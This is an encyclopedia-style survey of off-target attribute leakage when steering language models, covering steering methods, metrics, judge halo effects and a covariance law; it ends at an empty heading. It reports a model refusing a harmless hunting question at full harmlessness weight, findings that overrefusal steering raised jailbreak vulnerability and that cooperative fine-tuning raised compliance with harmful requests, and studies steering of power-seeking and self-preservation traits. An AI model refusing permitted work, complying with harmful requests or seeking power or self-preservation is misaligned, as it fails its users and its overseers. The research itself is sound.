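# Off-target attribute leakage when steering one preference dimension of a language model

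## Steering one attribute and changing another

Off-target attribute leakage occurs when an attempt to change one property of a language model's responses changes a different one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, finds the answer dry, and asks for a funnier one. The new answer includes a joke, but it is half as long and wrongly explains the colour as a reflection of the sea. The user asked only for humour, but length and accuracy changed too. In a similar result from research on comedy, *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) found that language models are still prone to working subtle stereotypes into their jokes.

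An attribute is any measurable property of a response, such as helpfulness, verbosity, humour, safety or factual accuracy. Steering is any deliberate change to a model's behaviour along an attribute, whether by prompt, preference weight, fine-tuning or edited activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes and generates text). The target attribute is the one the person steering wants to change, here humour, and an off-target attribute is one they want to keep unchanged. Leakage is a change in an off-target attribute caused by steering the target attribute, so measuring it requires comparing steered and unsteered behaviour. Leakage can also be an improvement. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which compares steering methods on eleven measures of side effects, reports that some weak interventions improved off-target scores.

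Papers use different terms for off-target changes. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel et al., 2025) uses "side effects", and *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry et al., 2026) uses "spillover".

### Ways to steer

The easiest way to steer a model's style is to ask for it in the prompt. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 13 style words, such as "friendly", "expert" and "polite", that recur in the prompts of published chatbot research. They gave these words one at a time to eight models. For each opening message, they asked for a styled and a neutral response of the same length, so that a difference in length could not easily explain the result. A judge model then picked the response that showed some other, unrequested style more strongly.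 If an instruction changed only the requested style, the styled response would win half of these comparisons. On average, the win rate differed from 50% by 16.6 percentage points. In everyday conversation, "friendly" made six of the eight models sound less professional. In one model's responses, Cho and colleagues linked this to words like "wonderful" and "lovely", offers of help and good wishes, which conveyed friendliness but also lowered the formality.

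A language model can change other attributes of a text even when explicitly told to change only one. *RATE* (2024), a method for finding out which attributes a reward model responds to, uses a language model to rewrite text with a single attribute changed. The rewrites also contained unintended changes to grammar and tone.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a model to follow numeric weights in a prompt prefix, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When they asked it which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed deer, ducks and elk with all the weight on helpfulness. At equal weights it added advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refused to answer. The same kind of prefix barely changed the base model's responses, so the training is essential. Two related systems, Rewards-in-Context and SteerLM, put a target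 score for each attribute into the prompt, which requires knowing the range of every score beforehand. A target score can specify that an attribute should stay at its present level, which a percentage can't do because it only expresses priority.

Merging moves the work from the prompt to the model's parameters. A method called Rewarded Soups trains one copy of a model per attribute and then averages the copies:

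$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\theta^{(m)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of attributes, $\theta^{(m)}$ denotes the parameters of the copy trained on attribute $m$, and $w_m$ is that copy's share in the mixture. A new mixture needs no new training. Lee and colleagues point out that the method's weakness is that it assumes a kind of linearity in the parameters, since a combination rule produces the intermediate models and no training step optimizes them.

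Hunter and colleagues raised 24 traits one at a time in three models, using system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, or reinforcement learning with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. Over 237 successful runs, the other traits shifted on average about a quarter as much as the intended one. Some of the effects are hard to guess; for instance, fine-tuning on cooperative responses raised compliance with harmful requests in all three models. Leakage also depends on the steering method. Fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning aimed at the same trait shifted the other traits in only moderately similar patterns (a rank correlation of 0.42), so a result for one method does not necessarily carry over to another. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, model and method once and used a single judge model, so the individual effects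 are less certain than the overall pattern.

Steering vectors leave the parameters alone and edit the activations while the model writes. In the version that Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use, the researcher collects activations on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it, and takes the difference of the two averages as a direction $v$. At a chosen layer $\ell$ of the network, the activation $h_\ell$ then becomes

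$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\bar{n}_\ell\,v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\bar{n}_\ell$ is a scaling factor that makes strengths comparable between layers. Concision, refusal and helpfulness are all behaviours that researchers try to control in this way.

### Rewards and the policy they produce

Several of these methods train a model against a score, and the mathematics of that training shows how an attribute can change unintentionally. A policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. A reward model is a second model, trained on human or AI judgements, that scores a response. Some reward models give one overall score, while others give a separate score for each attribute, called a reward axis. For example, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had people rate responses for helpfulness,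 correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and trained reward models with one output for each.

Standard training needs a single number. Scalarization combines the axes into one, usually by a weighted sum:

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r_m(x,y)$$

In this formula, $r_m$ is the score on axis $m$ and $w_m$ is its weight. The weights normally add up to one. The sum discards information about the individual scores. With equal weights on humour and accuracy, an answer that scores 0.9 on humour and 0.3 on accuracy gets the same total as one that scores 0.6 on both.

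The usual training objective rewards a high score and charges for moving away from the model that training started from. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, state it for a weighted sum of rewards. In slightly different notation it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

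The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized, so a small $\beta$ lets the reward move the model further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

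This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy, $\pi^{*}$, gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this for any reward function. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, and collecting the logarithms leaves $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) - \log Z(x)$ for each prompt. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

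*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The formula's form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that control theorists had derived optimal policies of this form by 2007. The solution assumes that the policy can be any distribution, and a real network only approximates that solution.

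For example, let the reward be 1 for a funny answer and 0 for any other, let $\beta$ be 0.5, and let the reference policy be funny 20% of the time. If 70% of its funny answers and 30% of its other answers are short, then 38% of all its answers are short. The optimum multiplies the probability of every funny answer by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, before normalizing. This raises the share of funny answers to 65% and the share of short answers to 56%. The reward has no term for length, but short answers become more common because the reference policy's funny answers are more often short than its other answers.

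The formula gives the same result whatever the reason for the association. Short answers might be inherently funnier, or the model might have learned from text in which jokes happen to be brief. Deciding whether to call the shift leakage requires information from outside the formula.

### Entailed changes, trade-offs and damage

Some changes in other attributes are part of what the request means. A more helpful answer usually has to be more correct, and nobody who asks for help would object to that. The ratings that Wang and colleagues gathered fit this pattern, with helpfulness correlating with correctness at 0.94 and with verbosity at only 0.06. But a high correlation is weak evidence that one attribute entails another, because it depends on which responses people happened to rate. In an earlier version of the dataset, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.85, although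 "helpful" presumably meant the same thing. Wang and colleagues think the correlation rose because nearly all the newer responses were coherent, so the good ones differed from the bad mainly in factual accuracy.

Hunter and colleagues have the same difficulty with pairs like power-seeking and self-preservation, which are related by nature. They list as a limitation that their figures count such pairs together with the surprising ones. The one-quarter ratio therefore probably includes some change that necessarily follows from steering the target attributes.

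In a trade-off, the two attributes are distinct, but no available response has more of one without less of the other. The Pareto front is the set of all such best compromises. For example, a twenty-word answer cannot contain a long proof, so a model asked for twenty words cannot avoid dropping the proof. One way to test a supposed trade-off is to search for a response that improves one attribute without worsening the other. Chang and colleagues did this for text rewriting by sampling many rewrites from the same model and keeping the one nearest to the goal. This reduced the error substantially, so the models could produce better rewrites than they ordinarily did, and at least part of the unrequested change was avoidable. The result depends on the model, since a larger model may be able to avoid a compromise that a smaller one cannot.

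Lee and colleagues note that when every attribute has a positive weight, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum cannot improve on one attribute without getting worse on another. This no longer holds when an attribute has zero weight, and it may then be possible to improve that attribute without making any other worse. A policy trained on humour alone can therefore lose accuracy even if it could have been just as funny without the loss, which is easy to misdiagnose as a trade-off between humour and accuracy.

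Steering causes general damage when it makes a model worse at nearly everything, for instance when a steering vector is so strong that the text becomes incoherent. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish this from subtler changes by testing fluency, general knowledge and mathematics separately from behaviour close to the target. One of their targets was overrefusal, which means rejecting harmless questions that sound dangerous. The steered models refused fewer harmless questions, kept their general abilities, and still refused most plainly worded harmful requests. However, they became markedly more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Neither a test for general damage nor a simple test of refusals would have detected this change.

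Ong and colleagues design their experiment to guard against this confusion. For each behaviour, they first find the range of steering strengths that does not make the text degenerate, and they measure side effects only within that range. They also add random directions to the activations as a control. These moved the judged scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, whereas the typical significant side effect of a real steering vector was 0.20 to 0.25, so disturbance alone can hardly explain the difference.

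Fine-tuning needs a similar control, because some of the change in a model's traits comes from training of any kind. Hunter and colleagues trained models on data designed to elicit no particular trait and found that traits shifted anyway. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the average shift across many targets was towards the base model, as if almost any further training undid part of the character that earlier training had instilled. Such drift does little harm to fluency, but it is unlikely to be leakage from one specific attribute, since it would have happened with another target.

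### Which attributes should stay fixed

Measuring leakage requires knowing which attributes the steering should have left unchanged, and requests seldom specify them. Chang and colleagues use a convention to specify them. They describe each text by four numbers, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and choose three at random to change. The target for the fourth is its value in the source text, so any change in it counts as error. With targets for all four, they can compute an orthogonality score, which is the share of a response's movement at right angles to the requested change.

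In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) let the user specify which values should change. Their preference vector has one entry for each value that a response might emphasize, and a zero means that the user wants no movement along that value's steering direction. They use the term "geometric leakage" only for movement caused by two steering directions overlapping inside the model, whatever the values mean. A user who regards two values as related and wants them to rise together gives both a positive entry, so a shift that would be leakage if one entry were zero is then what the user requested.

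In the weighted sum of rewards, by contrast, a zero removes the attribute from the objective and leaves it free to drift. Two systems can therefore accept the same list of numbers but treat the unmentioned attributes in opposite ways.

Cho and colleagues' score identifies shifts that run against what the similarity of the style words would suggest. They say it cannot show whether a shift conflicts with what a developer intended or a user expected. The person who wanted a funnier explanation of the sky would almost certainly object to the wrong physics. It is harder to say whether the shorter length was a fault, since it may have suited someone reading on a phone but not a teacher preparing a handout.

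## Measuring leakage against the requested change

Chang and colleagues score each text on several attributes and use the scores as coordinates, so a request to change a text becomes a request to move it in that space. They then compare the movement the user requested with the movement the model produced. *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* (Chang et al., 2024), a workshop paper, introduced the idea and attributed poor control to correlations between the goals users request and changes they did not request.

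### Requests and responses as points

A scoring function for each attribute turns a text into a number between 0 and 1. These scores are the text's coordinates in a space with one dimension per attribute, such as a square for two attributes or a four-dimensional box for four. Each steering attempt has three points: the source text $\mathbf{z}_0$, the goal $\mathbf{z}^*$ and the response $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the response, $\|\mathbf{z}^*-\hat{\mathbf{z}}\|$.

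This distance alone cannot distinguish a rewrite that is not formal enough from one that is formal enough but too long. Chang and colleagues therefore split the error in two. Let $\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{z}^*-\mathbf{z}_0$ be the requested movement and $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{z}^*-\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ the remaining error. One part of $\mathbf{e}$ lies along $\mathbf{r}$, and the other part, $\mathbf{e}_\perp$, lies at right angles to it. Then

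$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{|\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{r}|}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2},\qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{\|\mathbf{e}_\perp\|}{\|\hat{\mathbf{z}}-\mathbf{z}_0\|}$$

Miscalibration is the amount by which a response overshoots or undershoots the requested change, measured along the requested direction and divided by the size of that change. The orthogonality score is the response's movement perpendicular to the requested direction, divided by the total distance it moved. A perfect response scores zero on both.

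Suppose the first coordinate is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The source is at (0.3, 0.4), and the user wants a harder text of the same formality, at (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7). It has covered 0.3 of the requested 0.4 and added 0.3 of formality that nobody requested:

$$\text{error}=\sqrt{0.1^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.316,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.25,\qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}}\approx 0.71$$

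The orthogonality score equals the sine of the angle between the requested and actual directions, which is 45 degrees in this example, so it depends on the direction of the movement and not its size. A response at (0.3, 0.41) has hardly changed, but it gets the maximum score of 1 because all of its movement is perpendicular to the requested direction. A response that moves the wrong way along the requested axis, to (0.1, 0.4), scores 0. For an exact copy of the source, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Chang and colleagues describe copying as a trivial way to minimize the score. A copy has a miscalibration of exactly 1, so the two scores need to be read together.

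When a request names several attributes, the orthogonality score also rises if the model changes them in the wrong proportions. Suppose a user asks for an increase of 0.3 in each of three attributes, and the model raises only two of them by 0.3. The score is 0.58, even though no off-target attribute has changed. The score is therefore an upper limit on the share of movement that is leakage.

### A test with four text attributes

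Chang and colleagues chose attributes that a program can compute by rule, so that a judge model's errors would not be mistaken for errors by the model under test. They scaled each attribute so that 0 and 1 mark the limits of the middle 95% of values in 8,303 sample texts.

| Attribute | Rule | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | School grade level, from words per sentence and syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
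| Formality | Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, weighed against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Average length of a passage before its share of distinct words drops below a threshold | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

The test pairs each of 64 source texts, drawn from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, with 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 pairs. Each goal shifts three of the attributes by 0.1 to 0.7. A template turns the goal into a prompt such as "make this slightly longer and much more formal", and in the main runs the prompt also includes an instruction to change nothing else. Chang and colleagues sampled the goals evenly because requests in real chat logs are lopsided. For example, people often ask for a text to be longer and more formal but rarely for it to be shorter and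 more formal, so a test built from chat logs would seldom include that combination.

The lowest median orthogonality among the models was 0.718, for Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. That corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, with about as much movement across the requested direction as along it. This is better than chance, since movement in a random direction in four dimensions would have a median score of about 0.91. Larger models were better at changing the requested attributes by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Orthogonality barely improved with size, and Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

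When prompts asked Llama-3.3-70B for a harder text without mentioning formality, formality tended to rise too, and much of the sideways movement followed this pattern. Harder texts are often more formal, but the scoring rules do not require this, because reading difficulty is scored from syllables and sentence lengths and formality from parts of speech. The model also steered less accurately when a prompt asked for difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions (median steering error 0.535) than when both were to move the same way (0.404).

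The association between attributes could come from the source texts. To check this, Chang and colleagues fitted a regression to many rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B, predicting each attribute of the output from the source text and the instruction. They then examined how the residuals, the parts the regression left unexplained, varied together. Several attributes that rose together in the source texts moved in opposite directions in the residuals. The model therefore seems to add associations of its own, although this was a small analysis of one model.

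### Prompting, repeated sampling and training

Changing the prompt improved the amount of change more than its direction. Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to plan its edits first, gave it specific editing advice, and tried each prompt with and without the instruction not to change anything else. Editing advice without that instruction reduced miscalibration the most, lowering the median from 0.667 to 0.444. With every prompt, orthogonality stayed close to its maximum for many rewrites.

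Best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps whichever of $N$ rewrites lies nearest to the goal, was more effective. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median orthogonality of 0.673, below any larger model's single attempt. But doubling the number of attempts never lowered the median error by more than 0.031. The method also needs the goal's exact coordinates to choose the nearest rewrite, and a request for a "slightly longer" text doesn't provide them.

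Reinforcement learning could make good rewrites more common, so the model would need fewer attempts. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that rose as the steering error fell. They used only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and each training request named one of them. The table gives averages over 1,024 goals on texts the model had not seen in training. These averages are not comparable with the medians from the four-attribute test, because fewer attributes leave less room for off-target change.

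| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error cut that error by 60%, but almost all of the reduction came from better calibration. Average orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The paper's text reports a fall to 0.121, but its results table lists that figure for the best of 128 samples from the untrained model.

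The untrained model's low leakage score also partly reflects how little it changed the texts. In 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%) it copied the source word for word, which scores as no leakage, while the trained model never did. If each copy counts as zero, the untrained model's average for the remaining responses is about 0.169, a little higher than the trained model's. The overlap between rewrites and their sources, on a scale where 1 means identical wording, was 0.864 before training and 0.529 after. Since the trained model changed the texts more and a similar share of that change was unrequested, the absolute amount of unrequested change probably grew even as the total error fell.

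Chang and colleagues also report that training helped the model control the two attributes independently, citing a smaller gap in orthogonality (lower is better) between correlated requests (both attributes up or both down) and anti-correlated requests (one up, one down). The gap shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, but about 89% of the change came from worse scores on the correlated requests, which are easier. Orthogonality on those requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while on anti-correlated requests it hardly changed, from 0.330 to 0.317. Both attributes are also targets in these requests, so the score measures how far the model changed them in the wrong proportions and cannot show leakage into an attribute that should have stayed fixed.

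The model trained only to reward orthogonality reached an orthogonality score of 0.025, but its miscalibration was 1.463, so it typically ended further from the goal along the requested direction than if it had left the text unchanged. A model with a low leakage score may therefore not follow requests at all. Rewarding only calibration more than doubled the orthogonality score.

### Newer models

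The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Cho and colleagues made more recent measurements on eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. For each model and each of two kinds of conversation, they tested 156 pairs of a requested style and a different, unrequested one. On average, 55.8% of these pairs showed a statistically significant shift of at least 10 percentage points in the win rate against a neutral response. Leakage is therefore still common in newer models, at least in small and mid-sized ones.

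These win rates do not show whether leakage has risen or fallen since the models that Chang and colleagues tested. A slight but consistent difference can produce a high win rate, whereas orthogonality compares the sizes of the changes.

Pairwise comparisons show that leakage between two styles can be asymmetric. In everyday conversation, a request to be helpful made responses more outgoing, but a request to be outgoing made them less helpful. Similarity between the style words explained only 12.9% of the variation in win rates, so a developer cannot predict most of these shifts from the names of the styles.

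Cho and colleagues had more success with prompting than Chang and colleagues did, possibly because they named the affected attribute instead of forbidding all other changes. For each model and kind of conversation, they chose a pair of styles in which requesting one strongly affected the other, then changed prompts such as "be friendly" to "be friendly but professional". On average, this moved the affected style 28.5 points in the desired direction and lowered the requested style by 13.5 points. Three methods that trained the model or edited its activations lowered the requested style more, by between 21.9 and 26.9 points.

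However, this test counts a correction as successful whenever the win rate ends on the desired side of 50%, even if it overshoots. When Qwen3.5-9B was asked to be professional in task-oriented conversations, its responses were friendlier than neutral ones only 40% of the time. Adding "but friendly" to the request raised this to 73%, moving the win rate from 10 points below 50% to 23 points above it. That suits a user who wants both styles, but it does not keep friendliness at its original level.

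### The choice of attributes and scales

A leakage score covers only the attributes the researcher measures. In the worked example, a researcher who measured reading difficulty alone would find no leakage. A third attribute that also drifted by 0.3 would raise the orthogonality score from 0.71 to 0.82, even if it nearly duplicated formality.

Researchers differ widely in what they check for leakage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares steered and unsteered models on language quality, safety, and standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses a cross-effect matrix to record how steering each behaviour affects the others, drawing on a list of 67 behaviours. Even a long list can miss a change that nobody anticipated. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*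 (2026) looks for such changes by comparing the outputs of two models and describing the differences as hypotheses. One hypothesis might be that a model more often restates the question without answering it, and another that it drifts to celebrity gossip.

The choice of scales matters as much as the list of attributes. In Chang and colleagues' test, a tenth of the scale is about one school grade of reading difficulty or 143 words of length, so these count as equally large changes. Language does not require them to be equal. If the formality scale in the worked example covered twice the range, with the source still at 0.4, the same response would be at 0.55 instead of 0.7 on that axis, and its orthogonality score would be 0.45 instead of 0.71. The score also misses changes beyond the ends of a scale. For example, a text that grows from 1,600 words to 3,000 stays at 1 for length.

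A rule's score can also differ from a reader's impression. In one case, the trained model was asked to make a news story about a television talent show much more informal. The rewrite was full of "like", "totally" and "you know", and its formality fell below the bottom of the scale. But the filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the reading-difficulty score from grade 9.9 to 12.6. This counts as leakage, though few readers would find the chatty version harder. Chang and colleagues compared their rules with Llama-3.1-8B's judgements of which of two texts had more of an attribute. The rules and the model agreed in 84% of cases for length, about 73% for reading difficulty and formality, and 67% for variety of vocabulary. Guessing would give 50%.

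### Halo effects in judges

Humour, warmth and helpfulness can't be measured with a simple formula, so researchers usually have a language model score them. This adds another source of error, the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality, or of the whole response, influences its scores for other qualities. If the judge gives a warmer response a higher helpfulness score only because of its tone, researchers will report leakage that did not occur. A halo effect can also hide leakage, for instance when a charming joke causes the judge to miss a factual mistake.

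Psychologists have documented the effect in human raters since 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) refers to that research in explaining why its main experiments have language models judge one criterion at a time.

High correlations between a judge's scores for different criteria are a warning sign, because such scores contain little separate information about each criterion. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined several popular judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark, and found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria the judges were meant to assess. Correlation alone is not enough to identify the cause, because responses that are good in one way are often good in others.

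*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations by having twelve language models score 977 Portuguese school essays on five skills. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the skill's difficulty. If a judge still gave an essay unexpectedly high scores on several skills at once, the leftover correlation counted as halo. The raw correlations between skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the judges, but the leftover correlations averaged 0.26, so most of the raw agreement reflected real differences between essays.

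Human raters also show halo. When Sunkavalli analysed language model and human scores together for two sets of English essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two trained humans. This was a follow-up check, and the planned comparison had suggested the opposite. The measure also changes with which raters are analysed together. The same human raters had leftover correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed with the models. Sunkavalli regards the comparison with humans as unresolved, and these figures are too sensitive to the method to compare across studies.

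Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, use a test that is closer to the needs of leakage research. They take texts that humans have scored on several attributes and pick one attribute as the target. Among texts with the same human score on the target, they separate those with similar standing on the other attributes from those with very different standing. They then calculate how well the judge's target scores correlate with the human ones in each group:

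$$\text{CorrGap}=\big|\,\text{corr}_{\text{similar}}-\text{corr}_{\text{different}}\,\big|$$

A judge that considers only the target should do about equally well in both groups. All ten judge models in the study had significant gaps on at least some attributes, and every significant gap reflected lower accuracy where the attributes diverged. GPT-5.4 mini, which had the best overall results, still had an average gap of 0.15. This is a problem for measuring leakage because steering that works perfectly changes one attribute and leaves the others alone, which tends to produce the kind of text on which these judges are least reliable.

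Telling the judge to ignore the other attributes made almost no difference. For Llama-3.3-70B, for example, the average gap went from 0.183 to 0.186. Li and Chaturvedi had more success with DimCheck, in which the judge first writes out its reasoning and a model then deletes any evidence about other attributes. If a judge scoring relevance writes that a summary is disjointed, DimCheck deletes that remark before the judge chooses a score. DimCheck lowered the average gap by 0.019 to 0.025 in all three models they tried, but most of the dependence remained.

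Asking for each score in a separate call is simpler, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Sunkavalli's follow-up test with six inexpensive judges, it cut the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Li and Chaturvedi found a clear benefit for Qwen3-32B, whose gap was 0.164 with separate scoring and 0.205 with joint scoring. Separate scoring made little difference for Llama-3.3-70B, and Gemma 3 27B did slightly better with joint scoring. Separate calls prevent a judge from copying its earlier scores, but each call still shows it the whole text.

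The judge's final score may also be less precise than the information inside the model. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B as they scored news summaries separately on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each criterion, they found a distinct set of 42 to 87 internal features that tracked human experts' ratings. Li and Chaturvedi had found significant gaps on all four criteria for the same Gemma model and the same summary collection. So the model can represent the criteria separately and still produce scores that mix them.

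Fluency was the clearest case. Gemma's fluency scores had an agreement of −0.42 with the experts' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A simple classifier trained on the selected features reached 0.56. Gemma may have marked down well-written sentences for missing capitals, because the scoring instructions penalized formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. The classifier's advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because summaries of the same articles by the same systems appeared in both its training and test data.

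Agreement with human ratings does not rule out such contamination. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that uses only surface features of two responses, such as length and format. It reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so a judge can agree with people fairly often without assessing the intended quality. Chen and colleagues propose testing judges with edited texts. The verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the attribute alone and change when a minimal edit alters it. For the funny explanation of the sky, the first test might add a joke without touching the physics and check that the accuracy score stays the same. The second would keep the joke and replace the correct explanation with the one about the sea.

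## How correlated rewards and labels move attributes together

As in the example of funny and short answers, training on one attribute can shift another that has no term in the reward. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derive the local covariance law, a formula for how much a small training step shifts any attribute. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high when the other is low.

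### The covariance law

Let $s(x,y)$ be the score that training optimizes, which can be a single reward or a weighted sum, and let $\pi$ be the current policy. A training step of size $\eta$ replaces $\pi$ with the policy $\pi^{+}$ that maximizes the average score minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$. This is the usual training objective with the current policy in place of the reference policy and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$, so the solution has the same form:

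$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta s(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,e^{\eta s(x,y')}}$$

When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1+\eta s$, and the denominator is close to $1+\eta\bar{s}(x)$, where $\bar{s}(x)$ is the average score for the prompt. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x)\approx\pi(y\mid x)\,\big[1+\eta\,(s(x,y)-\bar{s}(x))\big]$$

Each response gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its score lies above or below the average. To find the effect on an attribute $a(x,y)$, multiply both sides by $a$ and add up over all responses. The change in the attribute's average is then $\eta$ times the average of $a\,(s-\bar{s})$, which is the covariance of $a$ and $s$. Averaging over prompts gives the law:

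$$\Delta a\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big(a(x,y),\,s(x,y)\big)\big]$$

The neglected terms are of order $\eta^2$. Lu and Jiang state the law for the rewards that make up the score, but the derivation requires only that $a$ be bounded, so the law also covers attributes with no weight in the score.

Suppose a model gives four equally likely answers to a prompt:

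| Answer | Helpfulness | Length in words | Safe (1) or unsafe (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 150 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 300 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 250 | 0 |

The averages are 1.5 for helpfulness, 200 words for length and 0.75 for safety. The products of the helpfulness and length deviations are 150, 25, 50 and 75, and their average, the covariance, is 75. A step of 0.1 on helpfulness alone therefore adds about 7.5 words. It also raises helpfulness by 0.125, which is the step size times the variance of helpfulness. The covariance of helpfulness and safety is −0.375, because the only unsafe answer is also the most helpful one, so the same step cuts the safe share from 0.75 to about 0.71. An exact reweighting of the four answers adds 7.35 words and gives a safe share of 0.711, so the approximation is good at this step size.

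Giving an attribute some weight in the score does not guarantee that it will improve. For a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance splits into one term for the attribute's own reward and one for each of the others:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=w_m\mathrm{Var}(r_m)+\sum_{j\neq m}w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j)$$

The variance term always pushes the attribute up, but the other terms can outweigh it. In the example, safety has a variance of only 0.1875. If the score is helpfulness plus safety, the safe share still falls by about 0.019 in the first step. Safety must have twice the weight of helpfulness for the safe share to hold steady, and helpfulness then rises by 0.05 instead of 0.125. Lu and Jiang saw a similar effect in one of their training runs, where helpfulness had the smallest covariance with the combined score and did not improve.

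### Why the direction can change during training

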